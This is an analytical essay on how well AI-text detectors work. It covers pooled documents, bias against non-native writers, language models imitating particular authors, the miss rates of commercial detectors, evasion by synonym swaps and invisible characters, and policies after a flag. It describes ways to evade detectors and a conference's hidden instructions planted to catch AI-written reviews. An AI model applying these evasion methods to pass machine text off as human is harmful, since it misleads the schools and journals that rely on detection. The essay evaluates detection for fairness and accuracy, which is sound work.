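Pooling documents is practical when a defender already has several texts by the same person. Rivera Soto and colleagues mention teachers, who keep students' earlier essays, and conference organisers, who receive several reviews from each reviewer. They argue that universities in particular should pool documents, because false accusations do so much harm.

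However, their experiment may not show how pooling works when one person wrote all the documents. An appendix describes the pools as documents "per author", but the paper lists 12,000 Reddit comments by 12,000 different people for this test. Each pool of human comments must therefore have combined the writing of many people. Individual habits largely cancel out in such an average, but they remain when all the documents come from one person.

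In the example with averages 0.3 standard deviations apart, suppose that lasting differences between writers account for 10% of the variation in scores, for both humans and machines. The AUROC for 50 documents by one writer is then 0.73, compared with 0.93 for 50 independent documents. Even with unlimited documents by one writer, it would reach only 0.75, the same as for ten independent ones. You therefore can't tell how much independent evidence a pool contains from the number of documents alone. According to the 2023 survey, Chakraborty and colleagues also worked out a version of their result for dependent samples.

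Pooling can also worsen a detector's bias against an individual. Suppose a student's essays score 0.3 standard deviations above the human average, perhaps because she writes plainly. A defender who sets the threshold to flag 1% of pools that mix many people's writing would flag a pool of 50 of her essays 42% of the time, as often as a pool of the machine's essays. Judging a single essay at the same false-positive rate would flag her only 2% of the time.

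People who write in a second language face this risk. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native English speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays, and all seven flagged the same 18. Those detectors are now old, but Schnell is still right that there is no single distribution of human writing. A detector that reliably separates one group's writing from one model's may therefore fail on other groups and models.

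The theory also assumes that one source wrote everything in the pool. Suppose a student had a machine write ten of 50 essays and wrote the other 40 herself. In the original example, with independent documents, the pool's average score would shift by 0.06 standard deviations instead of 0.3, and the AUROC would fall from 0.93 to 0.62. The defender would need 1,250 essays with the same mixture to get back to 0.93. A correct verdict on the pool still wouldn't show which essays the machine wrote.

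A single document can be a mixture too, for example when a person edits a machine's draft. Schnell leaves such texts out of his calculation. In practice, the defender would first have to decide how much machine help counts as machine writing.

### Passing as a particular person

A defender can avoid some of this unfairness by comparing a suspect text with its supposed author's earlier writing instead of with human writing in general. The evader then has to imitate that one author. The limit on AUROC still applies, since the two sources can be a single person and a model that imitates that person.

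In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested imitations of 400 ordinary authors of news articles, emails, Reddit posts and blogs. A language model received a summary of a real text and five other samples by the same author, then wrote its own version. The researchers trained verification models to judge whether two texts have the same author, and used them to compare each imitation with the real text. The table shows how often the verification models accepted the imitations as the real author's work, averaged over the four language models that the researchers also tested without writing samples.

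| Genre | Accepted without writing samples | Accepted with five samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 94% | 96% |
| Emails | 85% | 96% |
| Reddit posts | 53% | 61% |
| Blogs | 9% | 19% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that language models can approximate a person's style in structured genres such as news and email but struggle with informal writing. Their own results suggest a different reading, because a model given no samples of a journalist's writing still passed as that journalist 94% of the time. The verification models must therefore have relied heavily on content or genre. Adding writing samples raised acceptance by 10 percentage points on blogs, about as much as on emails and far more than on news.

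Varying the number of samples between two and ten made little difference. Imitations that passed as the author's work also did not necessarily pass as human, since GPTZero classified at most 54% of the imitations in any genre as human-written, and often almost none. The language models in this test, such as GPT-4o, are no longer current.

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested newer models and separated style from topic more carefully. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers with a particularly consistent style and asked six models to write reviews in that style about other kinds of product. They then used a style embedding to measure how far each imitation was from the reviewer's real texts. In a larger group of reviewers, two texts by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.37 apart. The researchers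 counted an imitation as successful if the distance was below 0.265, the value that best separated same-author pairs from different-author pairs.

| Model | Average distance | Successful imitations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.30 | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.45 | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.48 | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.49 | 1.5% |

GPT-5.2 Pro, the sixth model, never succeeded either. Most of the models' imitations were further from the reviewer's style than a review by a random other person.

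Gemini did better largely because it copied. One set of 200 imitations contained 743 sentences that exactly matched the reviewer's real texts. People do repeat favourite phrases, but comparing reviewers' own texts with one another produced only 58 such matches. Telling Gemini not to copy reduced its matches only to 690. Copying can fool a style embedding, but a defender who has the original texts can find the copied sentences with a simple search.

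The threshold was also generous. Texts by the same selected reviewer were only 0.13 apart on average, half the distance allowed for a successful imitation. A defender who knew this could set a stricter threshold for each reviewer, and fewer imitations would pass.

Gupta and Ishihara found that the most consistent authors were the easiest to imitate. The rank correlation between the spread of an author's reviews and the distance of the imitations was 0.66 for Gemini. It was positive for all six models, though not statistically significant for DeepSeek. But part of this correlation follows from the method of measurement, because if an author's reviews differ a lot from one another, even a new genuine review would tend to be far from the others. The researchers guarded against a similar problem when they studied the effect of topic, by measuring it without the style embedding, but not when they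 studied consistency. A comparison with held-out genuine reviews would show how much of the effect is real.

Each model's writing was also recognisable. The researchers trained a classifier on the imitations and the real reviews, and it assigned 87% of texts to the correct one of seven sources (six models and humans). It recognised more than 95% of the human reviews. It worked just as well with simple word counts as with the style embedding. However, it was trained on texts by the same six models, and might do worse on a new one.

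These success rates apply to people who simply ask a chatbot for an imitation. Gupta and Ishihara did not let the models use the style embedding to improve their imitations. They cite a 2025 study by Alperin and colleagues in which attacks designed to fool authorship verification succeeded up to 78% of the time.

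## Commercial AI-text detectors against imitated authors

Schools, journals and publishers can buy AI-text detectors. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tested whether three of these detectors recognise machine-written imitations of real authors, using the versions available in June 2026. Pangram and Originality.ai are supervised detectors. GPTZero relies on perplexity and on how much perplexity varies within a text.

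Epoch collected 495 human passages of about 500 words, five by each of 99 well-known authors. A third of the authors write blogs, a third short fiction and a third scientific papers, and all the passages date from before 2022. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) then imitated each author from samples of their writing. For each imitation, the same model also wrote a passage on the same topic from a plain request of a few words. This gave 297 imitations and 297 plain passages. Because the topics matched, topic can't explain why the imitations passed as human more often than the plain passages.

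| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Plain AI passages missed | 0% | 1% | under 1% |
| All imitations missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Imitated fiction missed | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitated blogs missed | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitated scientific writing missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports that detectors miss about 13% of imitations on average. The miss rate is about 3% for fiction and 26% for scientific writing, so a scientific journal that relied on the average would underestimate how many imitations go undetected.

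Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations (48%). With so few passages, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 65%. This miss rate was the highest among 27 combinations of detector, genre and model, so chance has probably inflated it. GPTZero also missed Gemini's scientific imitations most often (36%), but Originality.ai missed more of GPT-5.5's (39%).

Epoch assumes that dependence between passages does not affect the miss rates, because a model generated each passage separately. However, all three models imitated the same 33 scientists. If some scientists are easier to imitate than others, the misses will cluster by scientist, and the miss rates for scientific writing will be less certain than if the 99 passages were independent.

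The published totals also don't show whether the detectors missed the same passages. If their misses were independent, about 2% of the scientific imitations would pass all three (0.25 × 0.24 × 0.29). If the misses overlapped completely, 24% would pass, and a journal would gain little from buying a second detector. Epoch did not optimise the imitations against any detector, so an evader who did might succeed more often.

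### "Mixed" verdicts

Pangram and GPTZero sometimes label a text "Mixed", meaning that a person wrote part of it and an AI the rest. None of the test passages had mixed authorship, so Epoch counted "Mixed" as a miss. Counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's miss rate for imitations from 10.1% to 6.1%, and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%. About 12 of Pangram's 30 misses were "Mixed" verdicts. Epoch gives these figures only for all genres together, so the effect on scientific writing is unknown.

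In this test, counting "Mixed" as a detection would have added no false positives, because neither detector returned it for any human passage. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), however, reports false positives on university application essays from before ChatGPT. Both detectors seldom labelled these essays "AI", but Pangram's false-positive rate was much higher when "Mixed" counted too. GPTZero's rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "Mixed" and also accepted lower-confidence verdicts. A "Mixed" verdict may justify a closer look at a text, but it is weaker evidence than "AI".

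### Why science is the hardest genre

Epoch reports the high miss rate for science but doesn't explain it. The detectors had difficulty only when a model imitated a particular scientist. They caught all but one of the plain scientific passages, so scientific topics or formal vocabulary can't fully explain the misses.

Formulas are one candidate. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) removed passages from mathematics-heavy papers written between 2019 and 2021 and had language models fill each gap in the paper's style. They tested Pangram on both the LaTeX source (the typesetting code many scientists write in) and text extracted from PDFs. The table shows the share of passages by leading language models that each detector caught.

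| Detector and input | Ordinary paragraphs | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.3.2, LaTeX source | 58% | 13% |
| Pangram 4, LaTeX source | 80% | 36% |
| Pangram 4, extracted text | 69% | 32% |
| Huang and colleagues' text detector, extracted text | 92% | 88% |

Epoch tested version 3.3.2. The paragraphs and the proofs came from the same kind of paper, and the models imitated the surrounding text in both cases, so the gap between them is probably due to the mathematics. The samples that Epoch gave its models may have contained formulas that the models then imitated, while a plain request may have produced ordinary prose. Nobody has tested this on Epoch's passages.

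AI-written mathematics can still be detected. Huang and colleagues trained their own detector on mathematical passages, and it caught 88% of the AI proofs at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Pangram's trouble therefore looks like distribution shift, although its threshold is also part of the problem. When the researchers reset Pangram 4's threshold to give the same false-positive rate, the share of AI proofs it caught rose from 36% to 88% on LaTeX source and from 32% to 66% on extracted text. Pangram had scored many AI proofs above nearly all human ones, but still below its default threshold. The new threshold is imprecise, because 0.1% of the 3,000 human passages used to set it is only three passages.

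Scientific conventions could also matter, because a writer who must state a definition or describe a standard method has fewer ways to phrase it and so would leave fewer signs of who chose the words. But the success of the specially trained detector suggests that enough signs remain for detection, at least in mathematics.

Copying may also explain some of Pangram's misses. Gemini produced 16 of the 25 scientific imitations that Pangram missed, and in the study by Gupta and Ishihara it copied many sentences when it imitated Amazon reviewers. Epoch reports no check for copied sentences, so this explanation is also a guess.

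Detectors can sometimes recognise AI use in academic text. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes a comparison of four detectors on 160 academic papers, in which Pangram identified AI use in 37 of 40 papers that a person had rewritten from AI text.

### Error rates and caps on false accusations

In an earlier test, Pangram and GPTZero missed a far smaller share of AI text than they did of Epoch's imitations, but Originality.ai did not. That test, reported in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), used 1,992 human passages from news, blogs, novels, résumés and two kinds of customer review. Four language models wrote a counterpart to each passage. The table shows the results at a threshold of 0.5 on each detector's scale, with the range across the four models.

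| Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | AI text missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.00% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.71% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.11% | 2.7% to 37.3% |

These figures are weak evidence about imitated authors. The researchers told the models to keep the content of each passage but not its wording or its typically human features, which is nearly the opposite of imitation. They also included no scientific writing.

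Most of Originality.ai's misses came from using a threshold of 0.5. At that threshold it missed 37% of Claude Opus 4's texts, but it missed at most 4.4% in any genre when Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each. They chose and tested these thresholds on the same passages, however, so a customer would probably see somewhat worse results.

Jabarian and Imas recommend that an institution first decide how many false accusations it can accept. A school might let a detector flag at most 0.5% of human essays. It would then set each detector's threshold to meet this cap and buy the detector that missed the least AI text. Pangram was the only detector to meet a 0.5% cap without missing much more AI text.

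Pangram still missed only about 1% of most models' text with its false-positive rate capped at 0.01%. But 1,992 human passages are too few to confirm a rate that low. Even if Pangram flagged none of them, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.15%.

Originality.ai's results show that a detector's false-positive rate can be very different on other text. In the 2025 test, it flagged about one human passage in 900, and half of the passages came from novels. In Epoch's test, it flagged 16 of 165 passages of human fiction, almost 10%. The novels were older than Epoch's short stories, and the company may have changed the detector between the tests, but neither study shows which difference mattered.

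Newer versions of Pangram have been tested on larger samples. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found that Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human documents in English. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model, flagged one of them when asked only to judge who had written the text. Both recognised 97% of fully AI-written texts. One of the researchers works for Pangram Labs. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period. Each sample puts the upper limit of Pangram's false-positive rate at about 0.03% for its kind of text.

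Most of this evidence comes from older writing, because nobody can be sure that a recent text is fully human. If people have since picked up phrases from AI, false alarms could have become more common. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram classified as human, but Desai and colleagues could not determine which detector was right.

### Altering human text as well

Epoch took its human passages word for word from archived copies. In practice, people run their texts through grammar software or paste them from web pages that contain invisible characters. Most studies of evasion alter only the machine text, but Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, altered the human text too. They tested nine openly available detectors, not the three commercial ones, at thresholds that flagged 1% of unaltered human text.

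On a scale where unaltered human texts average 0 and unaltered machine texts average 1, inserting invisible characters raised human scores by 2.3 and machine scores by 1.4 in one of the researchers' tests. A one-sided test, which compares the altered machine texts with untouched human texts, shows improved detection because the averages are now 2.4 and 0. But the altered human texts average 2.3, so when both kinds are altered, the detector can hardly tell them apart and flags nearly every text.

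A simple detector based on word probabilities had an AUROC of 0.75 on unaltered text. After invisible characters were added, its one-sided AUROC was almost 1.00, while its two-sided AUROC was 0.58. The detector flagged 98% of altered human documents in one collection and all 1,440 in another. Of 162 combinations of detector and alteration, 39 seemed to raise the AUROC in one-sided tests, but none raised it significantly in two-sided tests.

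A detector that is more accurate on unaltered text can do worse on altered text. Fast-DetectGPT distinguished unaltered human and AI texts more accurately when it used a stronger language model, but it also flagged 99.9% of the altered human documents, compared with 2% for a weaker version.

Removing the invisible characters before scoring lowered the simple detector's false-positive rate from 98.5% back to 1.0%. A commercial detector may already remove them. A customer could find out by running the same human documents through it with and without the characters.

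Other changes are harder to reverse. Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms cut the share of machine text that Binoculars caught from 74% to 30%, but it caused almost no false alarms in the detectors based on word probabilities. Short texts were a separate risk, as RADAR, a trained detector, flagged 61% of human texts that the researchers had cut to 50 words.

Binoculars flagged 14% of human texts that an AI tool had paraphrased, but such flags are not clearly errors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) notes that a flag on a lightly edited human text can be either a correct detection of AI involvement or a false accusation against a human author. Which one it is depends on the institution's rules.

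### Ten thousand manuscripts

Suppose a journal receives 10,000 manuscripts, 9,500 written by people and 500 by AI imitating scientific authors. If the detector misses a quarter of the imitations, as Pangram did in Epoch's test, it correctly flags 375.

The number of false flags is harder to predict. Pangram flagged none of Epoch's 495 human passages, but a detector with a low false-positive rate could also do that by luck. If the true rate is r and the passages are independent, the chance of no false positives in n passages is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

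$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The limit is 0.60% if all 495 passages count as independent. But each author contributed five passages, and a detector that misjudges one might misjudge the others. If only the 99 authors count as independent, the limit is 3.0%.

To measure false positives on manuscripts like the journal's, Evanko and Di Natale of the American Association for Cancer Research ran a detector on abstracts submitted to ten of the association's journals. It flagged 40 of the 18,467 abstracts submitted before ChatGPT's release, or 0.22% (*Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*). The table applies each rate to the 9,500 human manuscripts.

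| Evidence | False-positive rate | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch, 495 independent passages | up to 0.60% | up to 57 | at least 87% |
| Epoch, 99 independent authors | up to 3.0% | up to 283 | at least 57% |
| AACR, 40 of 18,467 abstracts | 0.22% | 21 | 95% |
| Desai and colleagues, none of 9,687 documents | up to 0.03% | up to 3 | at least 99% |

The limits from Epoch's data are high because the sample is small, not because anyone observed that many errors. A cautious journal might count only the 33 scientists, which would raise the limit to 8.7%. The last row comes from a test of a later version of Pangram on a mixture of genres, so it can't replace a test on the journal's own older manuscripts.

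The share of correct flags also depends on the base rate, the proportion of manuscripts that are AI-written. With only 50 imitations among the 10,000 manuscripts, the same detector would correctly flag about 38 of them. At a false-positive rate of 0.60%, it would also flag about 60 human manuscripts, so most accusations would be false.

At the AACR, where the base rate was high, the detector flagged 2,749 of 11,959 abstracts (23%) in 2024. At a false-positive rate of 0.22%, no more than about 26 of those flags would be wrong. But the detector could not distinguish abstracts written by AI from those AI had only translated or edited. Authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely to be flagged as authors elsewhere, and translation may account for much of that difference.

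A complete manuscript, like a pool of documents, gives a detector more evidence than a 500-word passage. But it also creates more chances for a false positive if one flagged passage is enough to label the whole manuscript AI-written. With ten independent passages and a false-positive rate of 0.1% for each, the detector would flag about 1% of human-written manuscripts.

### What happens after a flag

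The position-paper track at NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, required authors to write their papers substantially themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. Its chairs checked the submissions with Pangram 3.3.2, which divides a paper into sections and reports the share it classifies as AI-written. Pangram flagged every section in 28% of the papers.

The chairs considered this surprisingly high and switched to sections of about 100 words instead of 250 to 350, so that a short AI-written stretch would not cause the text around it to be counted as AI-written. The share of papers with a score of at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The shorter sections also made the detector less sensitive. Of ten papers that the chairs had generated with ChatGPT, only seven still scored 90% or more.

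The chairs rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, without an ordinary right of appeal. A score of 90% was enough on its own for rejection. The threshold was 80% for some authors, such as those who had another paper rejected by the chairs, and 50% for those who had declared that they used no AI or had declared nothing. The 50% threshold is particularly risky because innocent authors would also declare that they had used no AI.

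Another 123 papers scored between 80% and 90%, and their authors could appeal. They had to supply version histories from before and after the AI edits and show that the AI had added no new substance.

As a control, the chairs ran Pangram on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, and none scored 50% or higher. By the formula above, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.9%, or about 18 of the 971 submissions. False positives could therefore explain some of the 178 rejections, but not plausibly all of them. The chairs also edited ten short texts in permitted ways, and Pangram flagged none of the results. They did not test imitations of human authors, which might have passed.

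The AACR requires authors to disclose AI use, but fewer than a quarter did, according to a *Nature* report excerpted in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025). AACR journals banned AI from peer review in late 2023. Evanko and Di Natale write that detections in reviews then fell by more than 50%, but the counts they give fell from 46 to 34, which is 26%. Detections soon began to rise again.

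Other conferences rely on evidence that a person can check. Pangram classified 21% of the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations as fully AI-generated. According to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, the organisers' policy targets false claims, invented references and other signs of careless AI use. Senior organisers examine problem cases, and reviewers at fault may have their own papers rejected.

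The International Conference on Machine Learning, which banned AI from reviewing, hid instructions in the papers it sent out. These told any AI reading a paper to include certain phrases in its review. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that the trap caught about 2% of authors and that the organisers rejected their papers. This method doesn't depend on style, so imitating a human reviewer would not defeat it, although removing the hidden text would.

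Practice in teaching and publishing is less settled. In its guidance, the University of Kentucky calls detectors a controversial way to enforce academic integrity and warns that their accuracy can change within a semester. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, told NPR that he does not screen manuscripts with detectors. He thinks they could help overwhelmed editors who check the findings, but he also thinks an editor who suspects AI use should at most reject the manuscript, not accuse the writer.

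An accusation of AI use can do damage even when it is not upheld. In May 2026, critics accused a writer of using AI for a story that later won the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Many people mocked the magazine *Granta*, which had published the story, for asking Claude whether an AI had written it. The organisers cleared the writer. Desai and colleagues argue that *Granta* used this method only a few months too early, since the newest general-purpose models now match specialised detectors. Even so, such a model's answer doesn't prove authorship any more than a detector's score does.

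Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter, told NPR that a prospective client had rejected her after several detectors flagged a sample she had written herself. The client said the reasons were experience and fit. McGraw now avoids dashes and certain words, and sometimes leaves out commas, hoping her writing will look human.
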